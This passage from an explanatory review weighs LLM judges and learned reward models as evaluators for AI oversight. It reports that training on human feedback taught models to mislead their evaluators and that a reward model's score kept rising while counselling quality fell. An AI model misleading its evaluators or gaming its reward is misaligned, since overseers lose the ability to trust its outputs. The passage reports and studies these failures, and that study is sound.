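where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the other model got wrong. On the school maths problems, this limit was about 7%. For a judge that could solve only half of the problems, it would be 50%. The guarantee therefore weakens as the work approaches the limits of the judge's ability, and it doesn't cover essays or advice, which have no single answer to match.

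A stronger trusted model can correct more errors, but only those it is able to recognise. Human reviewers have the same limit. They miss many errors even when nobody is trying to deceive them, and Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators. If a person approves a convincing mistake, storing that verdict as a correction teaches the evaluator to approve similar ones.

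*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that rubrics updated during training adapt only to behaviour the system has already produced, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize has this limitation. Waiting for an error to appear may be acceptable for a verbal habit such as saying "Okay", but not for an action that does serious harm the first time.

The case for using refined evaluators in oversight is that many important qualities have no exact test and people can't check every output. Baldo and colleagues argue that learned preferences remain valuable in such tasks because they capture qualities that are hard to write down. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution without an Oracle* that judges make it possible to optimise anything people can describe. Their system splits a request into specific requirements, and a judge checks each one and guides the revisions. After three rounds,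 the system met 61.9% of the requirements in a set of software tasks, compared with 39.9% for the best competing system. The comparison doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, but it shows that searching with a judge can work when the requirements are concrete.

The critics object mainly to trusting an evaluator's score on its own. Kim accepts that LLM judges can be useful for evaluation, but argues that their scores alone shouldn't decide whether to deploy an output, and recommends a program that detects structural changes. Zhou argues that combining judges doesn't help when all of them reward plausibility. The Sword Health researchers favour learned rewards, but their experiment supports the critics' concern. The reward model's score was still rising when the counselling got worse, and only the separate benchmark revealed the decline.
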